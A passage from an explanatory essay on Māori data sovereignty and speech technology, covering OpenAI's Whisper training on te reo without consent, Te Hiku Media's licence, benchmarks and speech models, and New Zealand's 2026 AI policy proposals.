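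The complaint about consent doesn't depend on how many of the hours were really te reo. If only a hundred were, nobody asked permission to use them. Even the full 1,381 hours would be just 0.2% of the training data, so OpenAI could have left te reo out until it had permission, with almost no effect on the rest of the model.

How much anyone can say about the harm depends on how much Māori speech OpenAI took and what kind of recordings it came from. The 1,381 hours that people quote is an upper limit. Audio that already had English captions is more likely to have been subtitled television or online lessons than an elder's interview on an old cassette. Whisper is therefore a clear example of training without permission, but probably not of a company taking the recordings over which Māori communities have the strongest claim.

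### The request to remove Māori

The user mmitchell posted *Māori language governance & removal* on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. It cited the Papa Reo post and proposed that those responsible work with Māori on how others may use Māori data, then retrain Whisper without te reo and release it again.

Sanchit Gandhi replied for Hugging Face, which hosted Whisper but had not made it. He explained that retraining was impossible without the original dataset, which OpenAI had kept private. He suggested blocking Māori output instead. Before Whisper writes a transcript, it chooses a marker for the language it has detected. Anyone running the model can set the probability of the Māori marker to zero so that Whisper never chooses it.

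The block is a weak substitute for removal because the model keeps whatever it learned from Māori speech, and the block works only for users who switch it on. It would also deprive te reo speakers of transcripts in their own language, the one thing they might gain from Whisper.

Mahelona joined the discussion to ask what the data was, where it came from and how OpenAI had obtained it. He didn't want access to it. He also asked about FLEURS, and Gandhi explained how its makers had recorded it and that OpenAI had used it to test Whisper, not to train it. Gandhi had already told mmitchell that he knew nothing about the training audio beyond what was in the Whisper paper. A list of the source websites would have answered much of what Mahelona asked, and OpenAI could still provide one. It did not respond to Context's request for comment in 2023, and does not seem to have replied publicly since.

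### Selling te reo by the hour

Jones's prediction that companies would sell te reo back to Māori has come true in the literal sense. By 2026 AssemblyAI was advertising transcription on its *Maori Speech-to-Text* page at US$0.15 to US$0.21 an hour, for customers such as "call centers in Auckland". AssemblyAI does not say on that page where its Māori training data came from. It lists two dialects, "North Island (Standard)" and "South Island", so the far-north speech that Te Hiku Media has spent decades recording has no category of its own. OpenAI also charges for transcription, at US$0.006 a minute (US$0.36 an hour) according to its *Whisper* product page, although anyone with a suitable computer can run the released model for free.

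At these prices, te reo itself probably earns the companies very little. If each of the roughly 214,000 people who can converse in te reo bought an hour of transcription from OpenAI every month, the revenue would be about US$924,000 a year, which is trivial for a company of that size. The commercial value probably comes from offering many languages. OpenAI's *Speech to text* guide counts 98 languages that Whisper supports and warns that accuracy varies between them. Settlers wanted Māori land for itself, whereas a company that wants to offer many languages could drop te reo with little loss.

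Low prices could still lead to the dependence that Jones fears. Te Hiku Media has to pay fluent speakers to transcribe and check its recordings, so it would struggle to match 15 cents an hour. Customers who care little about the quality of the te reo will choose the cheaper product, and if enough of them do, the station could lose the income it needs to keep improving its own tools.

Poor quality also matters for the language, because learners copy what they hear. In Scoop (2024), Jones called it unacceptable that global companies still lagged in te reo pronunciation. He considered it a bigger problem that no proficient Māori speakers were involved in making the tools. He can consistently object both to companies using te reo and to their using it badly, because he traces both faults to the absence of Māori from the work.

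### Using Whisper for an Indigenous language

Te Hiku Media tested whether Whisper could be useful to it. According to a summary of the Papa Reo post, Best of AI's *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in colonisation*, the team trained the model further on recordings the station holds under its own licence. The retrained version made far fewer errors and added punctuation, but the team reportedly said it would not put such a model into production, on ethical grounds.

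Chaparala, Zarrella and colleagues (2024), who worked on Hawaiian, a close relative of te reo, chose differently. The title of their paper, *Mai Ho'omāuna i ka 'Ai*, comes from a Hawaiian saying that means "don't waste food", which they also read as "use all the data you have". OpenAI had trained Whisper on audio labelled Hawaiian and paired with English text, but not on written Hawaiian. The group wanted to know how well Whisper could transcribe Hawaiian, and whether adding Hawaiian text would help.

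They drew 100 clips at random from *Ka Leo Hawai'i*, a collection of recordings of spoken Hawaiian, and discarded those with faulty transcripts. This left 57 clips, about seven and a half minutes of speech. The largest versions of Whisper had a word error rate of about 22%. The researchers then trained a separate language model on 1.5 million words of modern Hawaiian text, which they used with permission. For each transcript Y that Whisper considered for a recording X, they combined the judgements of the two models:

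score = α log P_text(Y) + (1 − α) log P_Whisper(Y | X)

P_Whisper is the probability Whisper assigns to the transcript based on the audio. P_text is the probability the text model assigns to it as written Hawaiian. The weight α sets how much the text model counts. Of the values tried, 0.25 worked best, reducing the error rate to about 20%.

The gain was small but held up when the researchers repeated the test. The combined system still missed many long vowels and glottal stops (catches in the throat, written with an apostrophe-like letter), and it wrote *hiko* for *kahiko*, "ancient". Chaparala and colleagues attributed such errors to Whisper being built mainly for English. Even so, an error rate of about 20% with no transcribed Hawaiian in the training data is a good start for a language with only dozens of hours of transcribed speech. They also noted that the Māori audio in Whisper's training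 data might make Hawaiian an unusually favourable case, so te reo recordings may have helped another Polynesian people without anyone having asked Māori for permission.

The Hawaiian paper thanks Mahelona and Thompson, who co-wrote the Papa Reo post, for discussing the work. It also shows that a community can be careful about the data it adds while accepting a model whose makers were not careful about theirs. For a language with few speakers and little money, refusing such a model may mean having no recogniser at all. Te Hiku Media could refuse and still have a recogniser because it had already built its own.

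Jones told Context that generative AI could "absolutely assist" in reviving Indigenous languages, and he expected more digital systems to use te reo as the government pursued its target of a million basic speakers by 2040. His condition was that the communities the data came from should decide whether anyone uses it, and for what. He said, for example, that it is for Māori to decide whether Apple's Siri speaks te reo. By that standard, Hawaiian speakers may build on Whisper and Te Hiku Media may refuse to, but OpenAI should have asked both before it trained the model.

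## How community control works in practice, and its limits

Te Hiku Media makes outsiders ask permission first, mainly by keeping its recordings and trained models to itself and letting people use the software on its terms. Those terms are in the Kaitiakitanga License, a set of short documents, one for each tool.

### What the licence allows

The *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* is the version of the license that matters most to outside developers. It covers Te Hiku Media's Papa Reo API, an online service that transcribes recordings. Under it, the station remains the guardian of the service, and whoever sends in a recording remains the guardian of that recording. Senders can choose whether to let the station use their recordings to improve the service.

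According to Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, the licence forbids using the API for surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data, or building Māori corpora, which are large collections of speech or text for training software. It also forbids any other use inconsistent with the principles of Māori data sovereignty. Developers must sign a legally binding agreement to these terms before they get access.

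Without the ban on corpora, a company could run thousands of hours of te reo television through the API, pair each transcript with its audio, and train a rival recogniser on the result. The company would gain much of what the station's volunteers and transcribers had produced, without needing their recordings. Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License* has the same ban for Kaituhi, the station's transcription website.

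Rongo, the station's pronunciation app, has different terms. Te Hiku Media becomes the guardian of any speech that users share, and it may train its own models on that speech as long as the purpose fits the licence and the revival of te reo. A learner who shares recordings through Rongo gives up more control than a business that uses the API. Large technology companies similarly offer free services in exchange for data. The station can say that it answers to five iwi and has promised to use the speech only for the language, but learners have to trust it to keep that promise.

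### Why the station rejects open release

Open-source developers publish their software for anyone to use, change and sell. The station does not do this because, according to its API licence, most Māori and other Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from public goods of this kind. If the station published its model, a large company could put it into a product within weeks, while an iwi with no programmers might gain nothing for years.

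One objection is that the station has itself gained a great deal from open software. It built its first speech recogniser on Mozilla's open model, and Mahelona has urged other communities to "embrace open software & hardware". But Mozilla chose to give its work away. The volunteers who read sentences for the station in 2018 did so on a promise that it would look after the recordings. Publishing those recordings, or a model trained on them, without the volunteers' agreement would break that promise.

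The burden on Māori developers is harder to dismiss, since they have to apply for access too. The closed model protects te reo from large companies but slows down some of the people it is supposed to help. Te Hiku Media explains in *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) that it is a small team, cannot respond to every request and gives priority to Indigenous communities. The wording of the licence is also under copyright, so another iwi needs approval to reuse it, although the station links to a guide on writing one's own.

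### Enforcing it

The licence works best against people who have signed it. If a developer breaks the terms, the station can cut off access to the API without going to court. Suing for damages would be slower and more expensive, especially against a foreign company. The station would need a court with authority over the company, and perhaps another in the company's home country to enforce the judgment. The published licence doesn't specify a court or a penalty, though the signed agreement may be more specific. The station would also have to discover the breach first, and it is very hard to trace a transcript that a company has quietly used for training.

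Anyone who scrapes audio from the station's website has not signed an agreement with the station, which can rely only on copyright, with the gaps already described, and whatever technical barriers it puts around the site. Kukutai points out that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy. She concludes that the best defence "may well be Māori communities themselves".

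Some communities therefore rely more on the design of the software than on legal terms. Kukutai describes Āhau, a Māori company whose app lets families record their genealogy. The app encrypts the records on the family's devices or on a computer that the kin group keeps, so Āhau has no copy to leak or sell. Te Hiku Media could not easily do the same, because it trains its speech recogniser on many people's recordings together.

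### Computers in Kaitāia, money from Wellington

The station also controls the machines it uses to train AI. Lee quotes Mahelona on the eight Nvidia A100 processors, chips designed for training AI, in the station's "derelict, rundown, musky-smelling building". Because the training happens there, nobody has to send the elders' voices to an American company's servers.

Harley reported that in his 2025 Melbourne speech, Jones proposed a network of small computing centres that Indigenous groups would own and run on renewable energy. The centres would process language data locally, reduce spending on cloud services and employ Indigenous developers and linguists. The plan suits speech recognition, for which a handful of processors can be enough, but the centres would be too small to train the largest AI models, which companies train on many thousands of processors.

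Most of the station's known funding comes from the state. Mahelona put the station's funding at $15 million in 2022. The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment is funding Papa Reo for seven years from 2020, according to RNZ, so the grant is now in or near its last year. In August 2025, Waatea News' *Te reo Māori boosted by AI?* reported another million dollars for a pronunciation tool the station is building with the University of Auckland.

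Jones can regard this money as something the Crown owes, since the Treaty obliges it to protect te reo. But relying on it leaves the work exposed to a change of government or priorities. Sales could hardly replace it, because at the 15 US cents an hour that one American company charges for te reo transcription, the station would have to transcribe tens of millions of hours to earn $15 million. Public money has also made it easier to turn companies away. Gazibara wrote in *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights* that several large technology companies tried to buy the rights to the station's data after it built its first recogniser, and that the station refused them all.

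Relying on Nvidia is less of a threat to control. The company sells the chips and supplies NeMo, the toolkit the station used to build its current model, but it does not need access to the recordings. The station has already switched from Mozilla's software to Nvidia's, and it could switch again because it kept the data. Replacing the chips would be harder because only a few foreign companies make comparable ones.

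### What the station found wrong with FLEURS

Control over data also lets a community decide what counts as good software. Jones and four colleagues argued in their 2024 NeurIPS paper that the public FLEURS test is unsuitable for evaluating te reo software.

Duncan and colleagues marked the dataset's Māori sentences as they would mark a student's work. Translators had put the sentences into te reo from Wikipedia. One translator described heavy traffic as *taumaha*, which means physically or emotionally heavy. Others followed English word order, misused small words such as *i* and *ki*, or put macrons (the bars that mark long vowels) in the wrong places. Māori people appear in only four sentences, all about their arrival in New Zealand some 800 years ago. The reviewers heard just four speakers, two of whom pronounced te reo poorly.

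A speech recogniser could score well on this material and still fail on a conversation between two elders, so the station made its own test, Te Taumata, from its archive.

| | FLEURS (Māori part) | Te Taumata |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 4 | 37 |
| Sentences | 1,211 | 4,835 |
| Unique sentences | 421 | 4,588 |
| Words | 30,794 | 89,277 |
| Unique words | 2,033 | 6,402 |

Te Taumata holds about ten and a half hours of speech, divided into smaller tests. Its makers consider Native Sound the most important. It has four speakers born before 1930, who learned te reo at home with little influence from English. Other tests cover younger speakers, New Zealand English, and people who switch between the two languages mid-conversation. The team found few examples of switching in interviews, so they took them from community meetings, where most of the speakers were men. The subjects range from wartime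 service and forgotten plants used to treat pain to politics and healthcare.

### How accurate the recogniser is

The recogniser's word error rate on the station's own test fell from 27% for the first version to 10% for the newer one. The newer model has 120 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), compared with 1,550 million in the largest versions of Whisper. A smaller model needs much less computing power to train and run, which matters to an organisation with eight processors.

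As the model got better at Native Sound, it got steadily worse at FLEURS. Duncan and colleagues suggest this is because FLEURS contains no speech like the elders'. That may be right, and faulty labels could explain some of the drop. But the model may also have become too specialised, and weaker at formal te reo read aloud, such as a news bulletin translated from English. Only a well-made test from another source could distinguish between these explanations.

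Improving the model on elders' speech made it slightly worse on younger first-language speakers and on bilingual speech. The team accepted this loss because its community had prioritised the native sound. However, the team also says that younger speakers and second-language learners are most likely to use the technology. Community control let Māori choose between preserving the elders' speech and serving today's speakers, but it did not remove the conflict between those goals.

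The station also tested Whisper and Meta's multilingual model MMS on Te Taumata, but outsiders cannot repeat the comparison. The station withholds the test to protect the community's sovereignty over it, although it shares tools and tests with some others who work on Māori speech. Withholding the test also prevents companies from training their models on the answers. But the test gives the station's recogniser an advantage over Whisper. The people who built the recogniser also wrote the test, took its recordings from the archive that supplied much of their training data, and acknowledge that it favours far-north speech. The station could keep the recordings private and still let an independent examiner run both models on them.

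Public results can't be fairly compared with the station's 10%, which comes from different recordings. *Fleurs-SLU* (2025) found that Whisper's third large version got 13.4% of characters wrong on the Māori part of FLEURS, while Meta's SeamlessM4T got 54.7% wrong. A single wrong character makes the whole word count as wrong, so Whisper's word error rate would normally be higher than 13.4%.

The station's figures are also getting old. It published the 10% figure in May 2024. *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026), an IEEE Spectrum article, still gave the accuracy as 92% for te reo, the same figure reporters used in 2024, and 82% for bilingual speech. General-purpose models have improved greatly since then, so the station may no longer be ahead. FLEURS remains in wide use. In September 2026, *BuzzASR* (2026), a collection of more than 100 single-language recognisers, had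 no other test for 25 of its languages.

### The model that could not spell *whakamua*

A better argument for community control comes from a model that the station held back despite its improved score. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024), which Jones co-wrote, reports that the recogniser had been losing text whenever one speaker took over from another. The engineers trained a new version that handled these changes better and had a lower word error rate.

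The language specialists then read the transcripts. In the far north, many native speakers pronounce *wh* as *h*, so *whakarongo* ("listen") sounds like *hakarongo*, but everyone still writes it with *wh*. Earlier versions had spelled such words correctly, but the new one sometimes turned *whakamua* ("forward") into *haka mua*, which combines the word for a dance with the word for "front" and makes no sense.

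The team suspected that 930 hours of extra English in the training data had caused the spelling errors, because an English *h* sound is nearly always written *h*. It refused to release the model until the spelling was fixed. Adding about 90 hours from the 2018 campaign and more than 500 hours of synthetic bilingual speech fixed it and lowered the error rate further. The same specialists were willing to accept another new fault, a confusion between *ko* and *kua*, because the sentence was grammatical with either word.

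An engineer who looked only at the average would have released the first version. The te reo speakers at Te Hiku Media knew far-north speech and had the power to stop the release. A foreign company might have hired speakers to check that version, but they would have needed the same knowledge and power. This is good evidence for Jones's complaint that the big companies build te reo tools without proficient speakers, although the station is reporting on its own work.

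### A voice for Waikato-Maniapoto

Waikato researcher Te Taka Keegan and his student Kingsley Eng instead built their synthetic voice from recordings of one consenting speaker, the translator and teacher Ngaringi Katipa. She first read passages from books, which gave them four and a half hours of audio. She then read a list of sentences and rare words supplied by Keegan's brother Peter, a linguist. After cleaning the recordings, they had 7 hours and 45 minutes of audio.

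Eng got the best results by converting the text into sounds before training. Vowel length changes meaning in te reo: *keke* means "cake", *kēkē* "armpit" and *kekē* "to creak". Because Eng gave the software pronunciation rules, it did not have to learn every such distinction from a small set of recordings. He tried three open-source systems and chose Piper, which can run offline on an ordinary computer.

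The IEEE Spectrum article reports a word error rate of 6.78%. For a synthetic voice, this rate usually reflects how many words a listener or a recogniser mishears, so it doesn't show whether the Waikato software is better than Te Hiku Media's. The researchers also asked 68 fluent speakers, some of them Katipa's relatives, to tell the synthetic voice from recordings of her. They were right 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

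Keegan's view of ownership is close to Jones's third premise. He says the voice is Katipa's under ordinary intellectual property law, but from a Māori perspective it belongs to the collective, and her role is to protect it for her grandchildren. He has not released the model, and as of May 2026 he was discussing its guardianship with her three iwi, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa. Katipa agreed and was paid, and her iwi are to govern the model. This answers the hardest objection to collective control, that it means overruling the individual.

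The money came from Google, which offered Keegan an award he had not applied for, according to the University of Waikato. Google attached no conditions and claimed no share of the voice. A large company can evidently support Māori technology without taking the data, but iwi can't plan around unexpected gifts. The voice also depends on Catalyst IT, a Wellington company that donated a year of hosting and computing power.

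Keegan hopes that each iwi will eventually have its own large language model. Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Maori led sovereign AI* (2026) quotes him saying that Māori language and knowledge are "too important to hand over". Eight hours of speech are enough for one voice, but a language model needs far more text than any one iwi is likely to have. Even Te Hiku Media drew on volunteers from around the country to fix a fault in how it handled far-north speech. Iwi that want larger models will probably have to pool their data, and so agree on common rules for it.

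### Storage and common rules

The Data Iwi Leaders Group, which represents iwi on data matters, has begun some of that shared work by leading Te Pā Tūwatawata, a storage network for Māori data. A network like this could let smaller iwi store their recordings without buying and maintaining their own machines. Each iwi would still need terms like those of the Kaitiakitanga License to set who may train models on the recordings.

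The group's working arm, Te Kāhui Raraunga, published a framework for governing AI in October 2025. RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025) quotes its lead technician, Kirikowhai Mikaere, as saying that Māori data sovereignty was "really not about restriction". The group urged government agencies to adopt the framework, but it cannot make them do so, and the framework was not aimed mainly at private companies.

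### What the 2026 proposals would add

In August 2026 the Human Rights Commission, a state-funded but independent body, called for Māori data sovereignty to be a foundation of New Zealand's approach to AI. Its *AI and Digital Technologies* (2026) recommends a national strategy for digital infrastructure and a national system for assessing the risks of AI, which would cover private companies as well as the state. It also suggests ways for groups, not only individuals, to complain.

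Dayle Takitimu, who leads the commission's work on Indigenous rights, argues in a foreword that the law already requires the Crown to involve Māori in decisions about AI. She bases this on a High Court ruling that officials must use powers affecting Māori interests in line with the Treaty, even if the statute does not mention the Treaty. The ruling helps Māori in disputes with government departments, but it requires nothing of OpenAI or Lionbridge.

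The Labour Party made its own proposals in September, ahead of the 2026 election. Tukaki (2026), in *AI ON OUR TERMS*, reported that it promised a government AI office, an online safety regulator, safeguards for creators, and stricter rules for technology companies. Neither these campaign promises nor the commission's recommendations bind a company unless Parliament legislates. Protection for creators might help Te Hiku Media with recordings it holds the rights to, but it would do less for traditional knowledge unless the law also recognised communities as rights holders.

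The commission's most relevant idea for Jones is that the government should consider the liability of overseas technology providers. A liability rule could reach a company that sells te reo transcription to Auckland call centres, because the company would have New Zealand customers and income to lose. It would be much less effective against a model like Whisper, which people already run on their own computers.
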